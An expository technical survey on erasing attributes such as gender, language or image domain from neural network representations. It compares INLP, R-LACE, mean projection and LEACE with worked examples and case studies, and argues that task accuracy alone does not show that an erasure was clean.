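# Concept erasure from representations, and what task accuracy shows after an attribute is removed

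## What erasure removes and what accuracy is asked to show

Concept erasure techniques edit the vectors that a neural network computes for its inputs so that a chosen attribute can no longer be read from them. The attribute might be the gender of a person in a text, the scanner behind a medical image, or whether a picture is a photograph or a drawing. In *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues (2023) describe the aim as making the attribute as hard to predict as possible while retaining as much of the other information as possible. Pursuing both goals at once makes erasure difficult and its success hard to judge, though either goal is easy to meet alone. Replacing every vector with random numbers would remove the attribute along with all the other information, and leaving the vectors unchanged would preserve everything,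 including the attribute.

### One object, several kinds of picture

In *From photos to sketches*, Singer, Seeliger and colleagues (2022) depicted 42 object categories, half manmade and half natural, each as a photo cut out from its background, a line drawing with almost the same contours, and a looser sketch with distorted contours. They passed all 126 pictures through VGG-16, an image classifier trained on photographs from ImageNet (a large labelled collection), and recorded the activity at seven of its layers. The list of numbers that the network computes for one picture at one layer is the picture's representation at that layer. Many papers call it an embedding.

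Each picture in a dataset for recognition across domains has a task label, which is what it shows, and a domain attribute, which is how it was made. *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017) notes that a dog is still a dog in any medium. The paper's PACS dataset, a common test bed for this kind of recognition, has pictures of seven categories in each of four domains: photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches.

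VGG-16's representations contained information about both a picture's domain and its category. In the later layers, the drawings and sketches formed one cluster, well separated from the photos. To test for category, Singer and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the representations to tell manmade from natural objects, holding out six pictures each time for testing and repeating the procedure 1,000 times. In the later layers, the classifier did better than chance for all three kinds of picture.

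A small classifier of this sort is called a probe. Its success shows that a label is available in the representation, but not that the network uses it. VGG-16 mostly did not use it for drawings and sketches. It named 79% of the photos correctly, but only 14% of the drawings and 2% of the sketches, while people named 97%, 96% and 90%. A probe trained on photos to tell manmade from natural things did no better than chance on drawings. The category information was present for both photos and drawings, but in different formats.

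Newer networks have narrowed this gap but not closed it. Pajot, Morfoisse and colleagues (2026), in *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, showed a range of models 24 items as photos, as line drawings and as arrangements of simple geometric shapes. They then ranked the pictures in one format by their distance from a picture in another. In the best model, the correct match had an average rank of 2.2, where 1 would be perfect.

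Probes can sometimes identify an input's domain more accurately than its content. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) examines several networks that turn images of blood cells into representations. Linear probes identified which of four scanners had taken an image with 0.990 to 1.000 accuracy, while probes for white blood cell type reached 0.782 to 0.971. The paper links the strong scanner signal to the collapse of cell classifiers on images from a different scanner.

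### What people erase attributes for

The oldest motive for concept erasure is fairness. If a classifier that screens people or their writing cannot detect gender, race or religion in its inputs, it cannot use them. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced the most widely used linear method, gives two purposes for erasure, fairness and interpretability. In interpretability work, researchers remove a concept from a model's internal states and observe how its behaviour changes, to infer what the model was using the concept for. For example, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) erased the signal for one type of truth from a language model to find out whether other types shared the same directions.

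Privacy has become a reason to erase attributes because hospitals now share representations instead of raw images. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) consider representations of chest radiographs that a hospital releases for detecting pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The recipient can also use them to infer whether the patient has a chest tube, and so learn about a history of invasive treatment that should stay private.

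Erasure is also used to make models more robust to domain shift, in which performance drops on inputs from a source the model did not train on. *Explaining Domain Shifts in Language* (2025) applies concept erasure to image classifiers for this purpose, using photographs as the training domain and descriptions of other media (clipart, woodcut, charcoal sketch) to represent the shifts. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Sachan and colleagues, 2025) addresses the text version of the problem. A political scientist who clusters senators' tweets together with bill summaries may want one cluster about immigration and another about health care, but she will tend to get a cluster of tweets and a cluster of bills.

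Which failures are acceptable depends on the use. For the hospital, any leftover trace of the chest tube is a disclosure, even if the edited vectors are otherwise perfect. In an interpretability experiment, collateral damage is the greater danger, because a change in the model's behaviour might come from the damage rather than from removing the concept. The political scientist can accept a faint trace of the source as long as it no longer dominates the distances.

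### From adversaries to formulas

Concept erasure grew partly out of adversarial training, in which a network learns its task while a second network, the adversary, is trained to predict the attribute from the first network's representations. Training rewards the first network when the adversary fails. In 2018 Elazar and Goldberg reported that even after the adversary failed, a fresh classifier could still recover the attribute. The field also grew out of work on word vectors. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues identified a "bias direction" and subtracted it, but in 2019 Gonen and Goldberg found that the signal was still recoverable. Iterative nullspace projection (2020) repeats the subtraction, training a new linear classifier each round and projecting out the direction it found. LEACE replaced the rounds with a single formula that needs only means and covariances, and came with a proof that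 no linear predictor can then improve on a constant guess. Work since then has mostly targeted nonlinear traces. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) describes an uncomfortable choice between linear methods, whose proofs cover only linear probes, and nonlinear methods, which erase more in practice but leave it uncertain whether the attribute is gone or merely harder to recover.

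Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues describe two differences between concept erasure in the current sense and adversarial training. First, the network that produced the representations stays frozen, and only the eraser, the function that maps each representation to its edited version, is trained. Second, the edited representations are not optimised for a particular task. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) adopts the same setting. The eraser is therefore meant to preserve everything except the attribute, and whoever evaluates it has to decide which of the remaining information to check.

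### The same name for image generators

Concept erasure also has a different meaning for diffusion models, which generate pictures from written prompts. There it means preventing the model from drawing a particular celebrity, for example, or imitating a painter's style. *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) suppresses Van Gogh's style by projecting the prompt's embedding away from a direction associated with that style, and the generated pictures keep their main object.

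The linear algebra is close to that of representation erasure, but the standard of success is not. People judge a generator by its pictures, and one that never again paints like Van Gogh may still compute vectors from which a probe would identify the style at once. Collateral damage exists here too, and shows up as lost drawing ability. In *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026), an existing method called MACE scored 92.87% on generation in the object domain after erasing ten object concepts. The score fell to 81.25% when ten celebrities joined the list. ("Domain" there means a subject area, not a medium.)

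### The inference, and three questions inside it

Fan and colleagues erased source and language from text representations, then tested the edited vectors on unrelated benchmarks. Performance did not fall, which they took as "indicating that the embeddings are not otherwise degraded." *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) reports a similar result for images. After projections removed facial identity, ImageNet classification kept close to 100% of its earlier accuracy in all but one specialised model, and the paper concludes that there was "minimal utility loss".

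In the example of the drawings and photographs, someone erases the medium from the representations and finds that a classifier still names the objects correctly. They conclude that the rest of the structure survived and that the removal was clean. This uses a single accuracy number to answer three separate questions: whether the attribute is absent, whether the task still works, and whether the remaining information survived.

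Testing whether the attribute is gone requires a new probe, trained on the edited representations to predict whether a picture is a photo or a drawing and tested on pictures it has not seen. Any information about the attribute that this probe or another method can still recover is residual information. A probe's failure rules out only the kind of information that type of probe can detect. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022), a nonlinear classifier recovered gender with over 99% accuracy after linear erasure. The attribute can also remain predictable among inputs that share a task label, as chest tubes did among patients with the same diagnosis in the radiograph study by He and colleagues. Information that a linear probe cannot detect may still affect a decision because, as *Inference Dynamics* (2026) explains, it may be nonlinear, spread over other units, or already absorbed into later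 computation.

Accuracy on the task label directly measures performance on the task after erasure. The evaluator can use either a frozen classifier, trained before the erasure, or a refitted one, retrained on the edited vectors.

Showing that erasure preserved the other information in a representation requires measuring that information. The representation of a drawn dog may also encode its pose, its size on the page and its likeness to a wolf, and a classifier can label the drawing "dog" without any of these. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, therefore report two scores. One measures how well a probe still reads the erased concept. The other, which they call surgicality, measures how well probes read a set of control concepts that the eraser should have left alone. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues criticise earlier work for checking preservation only through proxy tasks. They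 compare each input's nearest neighbours before and after the edit.

Two hypothetical erasers show that task accuracy does not measure how much an eraser removes. The first replaces each representation with a code for the object's category. This removes pose, size and every similarity between animals, and it also removes the domain if every category is equally common in every domain. The second leaves the representations unchanged. Category accuracy is perfect after the first and unchanged after the second, so the two results would be identical on a dataset where the original classifier made no mistakes.

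### Reading the numbers

Accuracy is the share of correct answers, and it means little without the chance level, which is the score a probe can reach without using the representation. The four domains of PACS differ in size. *Fuse and Attend* (2022) counts 1,670 photos, 2,048 art paintings, 2,344 cartoons and 3,929 sketches. A probe that always answers "sketch" is therefore right for 39% of the pictures, rather than the 25% it would score if the domains were equal in size, so 39% accuracy after erasure is not evidence that domain information remains. Researchers often estimate the chance level by shuffling the labels and training again. In the blood-cell study, where each scanner contributed the same number of images, shuffled labels gave the expected 0.25.

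For an attribute with two values, many papers prefer AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Take one photo and one drawing at random and let the probe give each a score for how photo-like it is. AUROC is the probability that the photo gets the higher score, with ties counting half:

AUROC = Pr[s(photo) > s(drawing)] + ½ · Pr[s(photo) = s(drawing)]

A score unrelated to the medium gives 0.5 on average, whatever the ratio of photos to drawings. He and colleagues warn that an overall value of 0.5 can hide successful discrimination within subgroups.

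Held-out data, meaning examples used to fit neither the eraser nor the probe, matter more here than in ordinary machine learning. On the data used to fit LEACE, a fully optimised linear probe with a standard loss gives every input the same score, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5 by construction. That figure confirms the algebra but does not test whether the erasure works on new images.

Mutual information underlies all these scores. It measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero only when the two are independent, and it does not depend on the choice of probe. Simai and colleagues use it to define the ideal eraser. If X is the original representation, Z the edited one and C the attribute, the eraser should maximise the mutual information I(X; Z) while keeping Z independent of C. Their guarantees assume that the attribute is independent of everything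 worth keeping. When it is not, no eraser can fully remove the attribute and keep everything worth keeping.

Researchers cannot directly compute how much information a real representation carries about an attribute, and estimates for high-dimensional data are often biased, so they use probes instead. *LEACE* works with a restricted version, the information that a given family of classifiers can extract, which is a lower bound on the total. A probe that succeeds on held-out data is therefore good evidence that the attribute is present, but the attribute may still be present if a probe fails.

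By the same arithmetic, a label with seven possible values carries at most log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits, while telling all 9,991 pictures in PACS apart takes more than 13. If a classifier still names every object in the dataset correctly after an erasure, that shows only that the information in the label survived.

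## Removing an attribute with a linear map

The simplest erasers shift each representation or delete its component along a few directions. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers proposed several ways of choosing those directions, and the later methods need little more than each group's average representation.

### Subtracting each group's mean

Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2020), in *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations*, treated the language of a sentence as the attribute to remove. They assumed that each sentence's representation in the language model multilingual BERT is the sum of a part that marks the language and a part that carries the meaning. If the language part is much the same in every French sentence, averaging the representations of many French sentences isolates it, because their differing meanings cancel out. They computed this average for each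 language and subtracted it from the representation of every sentence in that language.

The method is easy to run and still in use. *SHIFT* (2026), a paper on search across languages, applies it to queries and documents as a baseline. The method's one practical drawback is that the user must know the group of every new input to subtract the right mean.

The subtraction also removed only part of the language information. Before it, a linear classifier trained on averaged word vectors identified which of 73 languages a sentence was in with 0.960 accuracy. Afterwards, accuracy was still 0.853, compared with about 0.014 for guessing.

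### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, let a classifier choose what to delete. Their method, iterative nullspace projection or INLP, starts by training a linear probe to predict the attribute. For a two-valued attribute the probe has a single weight vector w, and it responds only to the part of a representation x that lies along w. INLP deletes that part:

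x ← x − (w·x / w·w) w

The edited vectors lie in the probe's nullspace, the set of vectors its weights map to zero, so the probe gives the same output for all of them. A new probe may still predict the attribute from another direction. INLP therefore trains another probe on the edited vectors and removes its direction too. It repeats this, losing one dimension each round, until no linear probe is more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

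The first tests removed gender from GloVe, a set of fixed vectors for English words. After 35 rounds of INLP, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. Removing ten hand-picked directions, such as "he" minus "she", left linear accuracy at 80.7%, while ten rounds of INLP, which learns its directions, lowered it to 54.4%.

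A larger experiment used 393,423 short biographies, each labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions. INLP used 300 classifiers to remove gender from the BERT representations, and the accuracy of profession prediction dropped from 80.9% to 75.2%. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions, but two papers from 2022 suggest that INLP was deleting the wrong directions.

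### R-LACE and the adversarial game

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, set up erasure as a game between two players. A predictor picks weights θ to make its loss on the attribute small, and an eraser picks a projection P, which may delete at most k directions, to make the same loss large:

min over θ, max over P, of Σₙ loss(yₙ, θᵀPxₙ)

Here yₙ is the attribute of input n. The game is hard to solve because a mixture of two projections is usually not a projection. R-LACE (the R stands for "relaxed") lets the eraser choose from all such mixtures and updates the two players in turn with small steps.

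R-LACE's game has an exact solution when the loss is squared error. The best single direction to delete is the covariance between the representation and the attribute, Xᵀy for centred data. INLP's first step finds (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, the direction that best predicts the attribute. The two directions usually differ because the coordinates are correlated, and other coordinates can still predict the attribute after the best predictor is deleted. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) relates INLP's alternation of fitting and deleting to R-LACE's game.

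R-LACE and INLP differed greatly on the biographies. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues first compressed the BERT representations to 300 dimensions. R-LACE then deleted one direction, and gender accuracy fell from 99.32% to 52.48%, about what always guessing the same gender would score. Profession accuracy fell only from 79.14% to 78.86%. After one round of INLP, gender accuracy was still 98.98%. INLP took about 100 rounds to reduce it to 53.21%, and by then profession accuracy was 71.94%.

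### One projection from two means

For an attribute with two values, the covariance direction runs from one group's mean to the other's. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) remove this direction without training a classifier, a method they call mean projection. With n groups, it takes n − 1 projections.

They also attribute INLP's many rounds to its usual probe, a support vector machine, which places its boundary according to the examples nearest the other group and mostly ignores the rest. In their replication on GloVe, one mean projection reduced linear gender accuracy to 50.6%, a level INLP reached after 14 rounds. Mean projection also changed the surrounding space less. It replaced 8 of 120 nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words, while the full 35 rounds of INLP replaced 43.

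INLP raised the agreement between GloVe similarities and human similarity judgements from 0.373 to 0.489. Haghighatkhah and colleagues raised it almost as much, to 0.478 on average, by applying one mean projection and then deleting 34 random directions. The gain came mostly from having fewer dimensions and had little to do with gender, so a higher score after erasure does not by itself show that removing the attribute improved the vectors.

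### What LEACE proves

*LEACE* supplied the theory behind these results. Write X for the representation and Z for the attribute in one-hot form, a list with a 1 in the position of the correct group and 0 elsewhere. X has linear guardedness for Z when no linear predictor of Z achieves a lower expected convex loss than the best constant guess. (Convex losses include squared error and cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers.) The paper proves that three conditions are equivalent:

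1. X has linear guardedness for Z.
2. Every group has the same mean representation, E[X | Z = j] = E[X].
3. Every coordinate of X has zero covariance with every coordinate of Z.

The second and third are equivalent because Cov(Xᵢ, Zⱼ) = P(Z = j) · (E[Xᵢ | Z = j] − E[Xᵢ]).

Equal group means imply guardedness for any convex loss. Replacing a linear predictor's outputs within each group by their average cannot increase the expected loss. Because the predictor is linear, that average equals its output at the group's mean, which is the same for every group when the means are equal. A constant therefore does at least as well as any linear predictor. Conversely, if no linear predictor beats the best constant under cross-entropy, the slope of the loss with respect to the weights must be zero at that constant. This slope is proportional to the gap between a group's mean and the mean of the rest,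 so the gap must be zero.

The guarantee concerns loss, and accuracy can behave differently. Suppose nine photos in ten have the value −1 on some coordinate and the tenth has 9, while nine drawings in ten have 1 and the tenth has −9. Both means are zero, so the coordinate satisfies the theorem's condition. But the rule "negative means photo" is right 90% of the time. Training on cross-entropy would not produce this rule, because its rare, confident mistakes would add too much to the loss. Haghighatkhah and colleagues, who count misclassifications, warn of the same weakness, since a few outliers can pull a mean away from most of its group. They propose a version based on a kind of multidimensional median, which is more robust but requires much more computation.

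This may also help explain the 0.853 accuracy that Libovický and colleagues found after equalising the means. When 73 languages are equally common, a constant guess scores them all equally, and very small leftover weights are enough to break the tie. This explanation is a conjecture, but the result is a good reason to run a probe even where a theorem applies.

### The formula and its steps

To produce equal means with a map of the form r(x) = Ax + b, the matrix A must send the columns of the cross-covariance matrix Σ_XZ to zero. Many matrices do. LEACE picks the one that moves the data least:

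r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − E[X])

W is the whitening matrix, the inverse square root of the covariance matrix Σ_XX, and W⁺ undoes it. (The plus sign denotes a pseudoinverse, which also works when some directions have no variance.) P is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of WΣ_XZ. Read from right to left, the formula has five steps:

1. Centre the representation by subtracting the overall mean.
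2. Whiten it, so that the data have variance 1 in every direction and no correlations.
3. Project it onto the directions that covary with the attribute.
4. Unwhiten the result, returning to the original units.
5. Subtract this from the original representation.

For two groups, these steps amount to estimating an input's group by linear regression on its representation, then moving the representation along the line between the group means by an amount proportional to that estimate. LEACE does not need the label of a new input. If the user has the label, they can make an even smaller edit by subtracting the group mean, as described earlier, and adding back the overall mean.

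"Smallest" means that no other affine map with the same guarantee has a lower mean squared distance between original and edited representations, E‖r(X) − X‖². The result holds for every measure of length that comes from an inner product, so the user does not have to choose how to weight the coordinates. The distance is an average over the data, so a single representation may still move a long way. The formula also does not take into account which information is useful.

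### Four pictures in two dimensions

An example from the appendix of *LEACE* shows how the methods differ. The paper gives only the coordinates of four points; here they stand for one photo and one drawing each of a dog and a house. The first coordinate is 1 for the dog and −1 for the house. The second is the first plus 1 for a photo and the first minus 1 for a drawing.

| Picture | Original | One INLP round | Mean projection | LEACE |
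|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of dog | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Drawing of dog | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Photo of house | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Drawing of house | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Mean squared move | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

The photos have mean (0, 1) and the drawings (0, −1). Mean projection deletes the line between them, which is the whole second coordinate.

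INLP first removes the direction (−1, 1), which separates the media best because the second coordinate minus the first gives the medium exactly. After this round the group means are (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), so the medium is still partly readable. A second round removes the only remaining dimension and leaves all four pictures at (0, 0), a mean squared distance of 3 from their original positions, so neither the medium nor the difference between dog and house can be recovered.

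For LEACE, Σ_XX has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). Coding photos as 1 and drawings as −1 gives Σ_XZ = (0, 1). The whitening matrix W has rows (3, −1)/√5 and (−1, 2)/√5. The overall mean is zero, so centring changes nothing, and whitening the photo of the dog, (1, 2), gives (1, 3)/√5. The direction to project onto is WΣ_XZ = (−1, 2)/√5, which has length 1. The whitened photo's component along it is (−1 + 6)/5 = 1. Unwhitening that component gives (0, 1), and subtracting it from (1, 2) leaves (1, 1).

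LEACE moves the pictures half as much as mean projection because it uses the first coordinate to rebuild part of the second. Its projection is oblique. It moves points parallel to the line between the means, onto a second line that need not be perpendicular to the first. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) prove in *MidSteer* that the two methods are equivalent when the data are already centred and whitened.

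A classifier that sorts dogs from houses by the first coordinate scores 100% after either edit. Both edits delete the same direction, so an unregularised linear classifier refitted on the edited vectors can do equally well on either. Moving the vectors less matters mainly when the classifier or the later layers of the network are frozen, because they work best on inputs similar to their training inputs.

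The *LEACE* experiments removed part of speech (noun, verb and so on) at every layer of LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta. The model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with the LEACE method, and to 3.24 with SAL, a close relative of mean projection. An experimenter who used only SAL would have overestimated how heavily the model relies on part of speech.

Oblique projection can lengthen vectors. The drawing of the dog, for example, went from length 1 to √2. In some language models this growth compounded across layers until the computation failed. *LEACE* addresses this by blending in enough of the orthogonal projection to stop the total variance from growing, which keeps the guarantee.

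### What the user has to decide

With INLP and R-LACE, the user chooses how many directions to delete. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues advise deleting the fewest that stop the predictor from recovering the attribute. Extra deletions damage the representations. *Shielded Representations* (2023) points out that each one shortens the vectors, which would eventually shrink to zero. In LEACE, the data determine the number of directions, which equals the rank of Σ_XZ. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* first applies an orthogonal version of LEACE, then a nonlinear stage whose rank the user chooses.

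The data used to fit the map also affect what it removes. If most of the photos show dogs and most of the drawings show houses, the difference between the group means partly reflects the difference between dogs and houses, and every method above will delete some of that difference too. Even with balanced data, equal means overall do not imply equal means within each category. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues recognised this in 2020 and trained each INLP probe on people from a single, randomly chosen profession. Task-conditional versions of LEACE address the same problem.

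Erasers for several layers of a network must be fitted in order, from first to last, because each edit changes the input to later layers. LEACE's statistics can be updated batch by batch, so it can be fitted on a lot of data without storing it. In the language-model experiments, LEACE was fitted on about 4.2 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and evaluated on about 4.2 million more.

On new data the guarantee becomes approximate. LEACE deletes the line between the group means of the fitting set, and the true means lie on a slightly different line. The difference is what leaks. A rough calculation gives a sense of its size. Suppose two groups are normally distributed with the same covariance in d dimensions and are far apart before erasure, and that the user fits LEACE on n examples of each. The best possible linear probe on new data then has an AUROC of about

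Φ(√((d − 1)/n)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 768 coordinates this comes to 0.81 for 1,000 examples per group, 0.61 for 10,000 and 0.53 for 100,000. A real probe will usually score lower, since it has to find the leftover direction from limited data of its own. But an eraser fitted on a thousand photos and a thousand drawings may leave a good deal for a well-resourced attacker, even though its fitting set looks perfectly clean.

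All of this assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the old ones. If a different artist makes the next batch of drawings, the drawings' mean may differ from the photos' mean in a direction the eraser did not remove. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues list this assumption among the limitations of INLP and leave it to the user to verify.

### Counting the dimensions

LEACE removes at most k − 1 directions to erase an attribute with k values. The k differences between the group means and the overall mean sum to zero when weighted by group size, so any k − 1 of them determine the last. PACS has four domains, so erasing the domain from a 768-dimensional representation removes at most three dimensions, or 0.4%.

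INLP can remove far more dimensions than LEACE. In one *LEACE* experiment on BERT, the attribute was part of speech, with 18 values. LEACE reduced the rank of the representations by 17. Twenty rounds of INLP reduced it by 360, nearly half of the total, and a linear probe still predicted part of speech more accurately than always guessing the most common value.

Deleting so few directions is likely to leave task accuracy unchanged. The means of seven object categories span at most six directions. If these were oriented at random relative to the three domain directions, on average only 3/768 of their squared length would lie in the subspace LEACE deletes. Real representations are less evenly spread, but random deletions are still nearly harmless in large models. When the *LEACE* experiments deleted a random subspace of the same rank as the part-of-speech signal at every layer, LLaMA 7B's loss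 stayed at 0.69.

Deleting many dimensions can leave task accuracy almost unchanged. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues also tested a BERT model they had fine-tuned to predict professions. They used INLP to delete 100 of the 300 dimensions in its compressed representation. After they refitted the final layer, profession accuracy was 84.98%, down from 85.12%.

Removing an attribute can lower task accuracy when the attribute overlaps with the task. In the *LEACE* experiment on biographies, erasing gender removed only one direction from BERT's representations, but profession accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3% with the frozen classifier and recovered only to 78.1% after refitting. The correlation between gender and profession in these biographies probably accounts for more of the loss than the missing dimension does. Gaintseva and colleagues note that a method called SPLINCE uses the freedom of oblique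 projection to preserve directions useful for a task.

### When the attribute fills the space

At the other extreme, the attribute has as many dimensions as the representation. LEACE also works for attributes made of continuous numbers, with a guarantee that covers squared error only. Someone might want to erase everything that a second vector describes, such as an embedding of a picture's caption. If that vector has 768 coordinates and Σ_XZ has full rank, the projection P in the formula becomes the identity, whitening and unwhitening cancel, and

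r(x) = x − (x − E[X]) = E[X].

The map sends every input to the overall mean, or to zero if the data are centred. The guarantee holds because a constant contains no information about any label, and task accuracy therefore drops to the rate of the most common label. A categorical attribute with more than 768 values, as patient identity might easily have, can have the same effect.

Even a weak overlap can cause this. In *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views*, Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues (2026) construct a representation with four independent factors and a second vector with a noisy copy of each, at correlations of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3. At a correlation of 0.3, the copy accounts for only 9% of the factor's variance, yet exact linear erasure deletes all four factors completely. They are concerned about medical data, where a patient's psychiatric codes may weakly reflect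 how often the patient visits a doctor. Erasing everything correlated with those codes would also delete the record of visits, which might help predict who drops out of treatment.

Estimation error makes the problem worse. In a finite sample, even random noise has a small nonzero covariance with every coordinate of the representation, so using a 768-dimensional noise vector as the attribute gives Σ_XZ full rank. Unless the software discards small singular values, LEACE will then erase the entire representation, even though it contains no information about the noise.

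Tello Ayala and colleagues delete only the directions whose correlation with the second vector reaches a chosen threshold, so the erasure is not exact. In their example, any threshold between 0.3 and 0.7 removes the two strongly shared factors and keeps the two weakly shared ones, from which a linear probe can still partly predict the second vector.

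## Studies that removed a domain and kept category accuracy

In most published erasures, the attribute occupies only part of the representation space, and task accuracy stays nearly the same or even rises. Researchers have reported this for documents, microscope images and faces. Their studies differ in what they measured besides task accuracy, which affects how much we can conclude from a good score.

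### Bills, newspapers and court rulings

Fan and colleagues used LEACE to remove the source or language of documents from the representations of ten text models. Their first experiments used newspaper articles, summaries of congressional bills and executive orders, all labelled from the same set of 21 policy topics. They grouped the representations into 21 clusters by distance and labelled each cluster with its most common topic. They then measured purity, the share of documents whose own topic matched their cluster's label. Removing the source raised purity for every model and every combination of sources. With GIST-small, purity on bills and newspapers rose from 0.380 to 0.549. The smallest gain, from 0.289 to 0.290, was with E5-small on executive orders and newspapers.

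Other experiments used pairs of documents about the same event, such as German and Italian summaries of one Swiss court ruling. They measured Recall@1, the share of documents whose nearest neighbour is their counterpart. Removing language information raised Recall@1 from 0.175 to 0.826 for E5-large, a multilingual model, but only from 0.003 to 0.023 for MiniLM, a small model trained mainly on English. Erasure can uncover meaning shared across two languages only if the model encoded it in the first place.

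The scores could rise so much because these tasks depend on raw distances, which source and language had dominated. A trained topic classifier could have given the source and language directions no weight. Fan and colleagues found that Recall@1 improved most on datasets where one direction explained much of the variance (r = 0.79). The gains are therefore good evidence that source and language no longer dominate the distances, which is all the political scientist needs for her tweets and bills.

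The direct evidence on whether the attribute is gone is a plot of the two directions in which the documents vary most. German and French summaries form separate clusters before erasure and a single cloud afterwards. But Fan and colleagues fitted the eraser on the same documents, so LEACE made the group means equal by construction, and a two-dimensional plot cannot show what a nonlinear probe might find in the remaining dimensions. Such probes can still find a lot after LEACE. On photographs of celebrities, He and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.538 to 0.554 for a linear probe on new images and 0.863 to 0.903 for a small neural network.

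Fan and colleagues tested two of their erasers for collateral damage on 16 unrelated benchmarks of text retrieval and similarity, using MiniLM and an English version of E5-base. No score fell by more than 0.009 on scales where 1 is the best result. Each eraser deletes only one direction because it was fitted to two sources, but deleting a single direction can cause measurable damage. In a comparison in the paper's appendix, deleting the direction of greatest variance instead caused a "drastic performance drop" in retrieval on the legal benchmarks in both models.

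The harmful edit, deleting the direction of greatest variance, could score as well as LEACE on the task itself. When multilingual E5-base matched Wikipedia summaries of Supreme Court cases with summaries from the legal publisher LexisNexis, Recall@1 was 0.188 before any edit, 0.341 after LEACE and 0.344 after the harmful edit. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different versions of E5-base. Still, the task scores alone gave no reason to prefer LEACE.

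The benchmarks compare whole vectors, so they would probably miss the loss of a single property, such as a document's tone. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that where topic and source are correlated, the projection changes how topics are represented and may bias the similarities. Removing source information did not improve retrieval for English news articles that came from dozens of outlets, with only a handful of articles from each.

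### Detectors of machine-written text

The clearest case of a task improving while other information disappears comes from an older experiment, *Robust AI-Generated Text Detection by Restricted Embeddings* (2024). Kuznetsov, Tulchinskii and colleagues trained simple classifiers on representations from the language models RoBERTa and BERT to tell human from machine-written text. The RoBERTa classifiers were almost perfect on the kind of text they had trained on. When they were trained on one of five domains (Wikipedia, Reddit, WikiHow, arXiv and the peer-review collection PeerRead) and tested on another, their average accuracy was 73.0%, against 50% for guessing.

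Kuznetsov and colleagues used LEACE to remove grammatical properties that they suspected of tying a classifier to its training domain, rather than the domain label itself. Removing the top-level structure of the sentence raised average accuracy across domains to 75.1%. Changes in accuracy ranged from −8.5 to +13 points, depending on the property erased and the pair of domains or text generators. They fitted the erasers on a separate set of labelled sentences, so the LEACE guarantee does not extend to the Reddit posts and scientific papers on which they ran the classifier.

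In a second experiment, they searched for individual coordinates of the representation whose removal helped a classifier transfer from one domain to another, and set those coordinates to zero. With BERT, accuracy across domains went from 82.4% to 92.1%. The search had used two of the three domains in this evaluation, so the gain is probably somewhat flattering. They then trained probes for ten linguistic properties on BERT representations with and without the harmful coordinates:

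| Property | Probe accuracy before | After removing coordinates | After pruning layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 73.8% | 44.1% | 77.9% |
| Top-level sentence structure | 60.7% | 36.7% | 63.6% |
| Which word the sentence contains | 24.5% | 8.4% | 30.2% |
| Number of the subject | 87.3% | 72.7% | 88.3% |
| Tense | 89.2% | 82.7% | 88.7% |

All ten probes got worse after the coordinates were removed, including the five not shown in the table. Detection improved because the classifier could no longer rely on the probed properties, which vary across domains. Judged by detection scores alone, the edit would have looked like a harmless improvement.

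For the last column, Kuznetsov and colleagues made a different edit, switching off all the attention heads in BERT's first layer (the parts that pass information between words). No probe lost more than two points, but the detector's accuracy on text from unfamiliar generators fell from 81.9% to 77.8%. Task accuracy and the other information moved in opposite directions under both edits.

### Cells cut from the same microscope field

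In *When Cell Crops Share a Parent*, Ghosh, Mitra and colleagues (2026) erased an acquisition attribute from images and checked whether the erasure had the intended effect. Public collections of cervical cells consist of crops cut from much larger microscope fields, and cells from one field share its stain, lighting and focus. If a researcher randomly splits the crops into training and test sets, almost every test cell comes from the same field as a training cell. In SIPaKMeD, a collection of 4,049 crops from 966 fields, this is true of 92.6% of test cells.

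Training on siblings of the test cells (cells from the same field) inflates accuracy on SIPaKMeD. Across twelve network architectures, average accuracy was 97.14% with a random split and 96.18% when no field appeared in both the training and test sets, an estimated gap of 0.97 points. A random split also puts more fields into the training set, which could have explained the gap, so Ghosh and colleagues held the number of crops and fields constant and varied only whether siblings were present. Including siblings raised accuracy by 1.73 points, while adding fields without siblings did not raise it.

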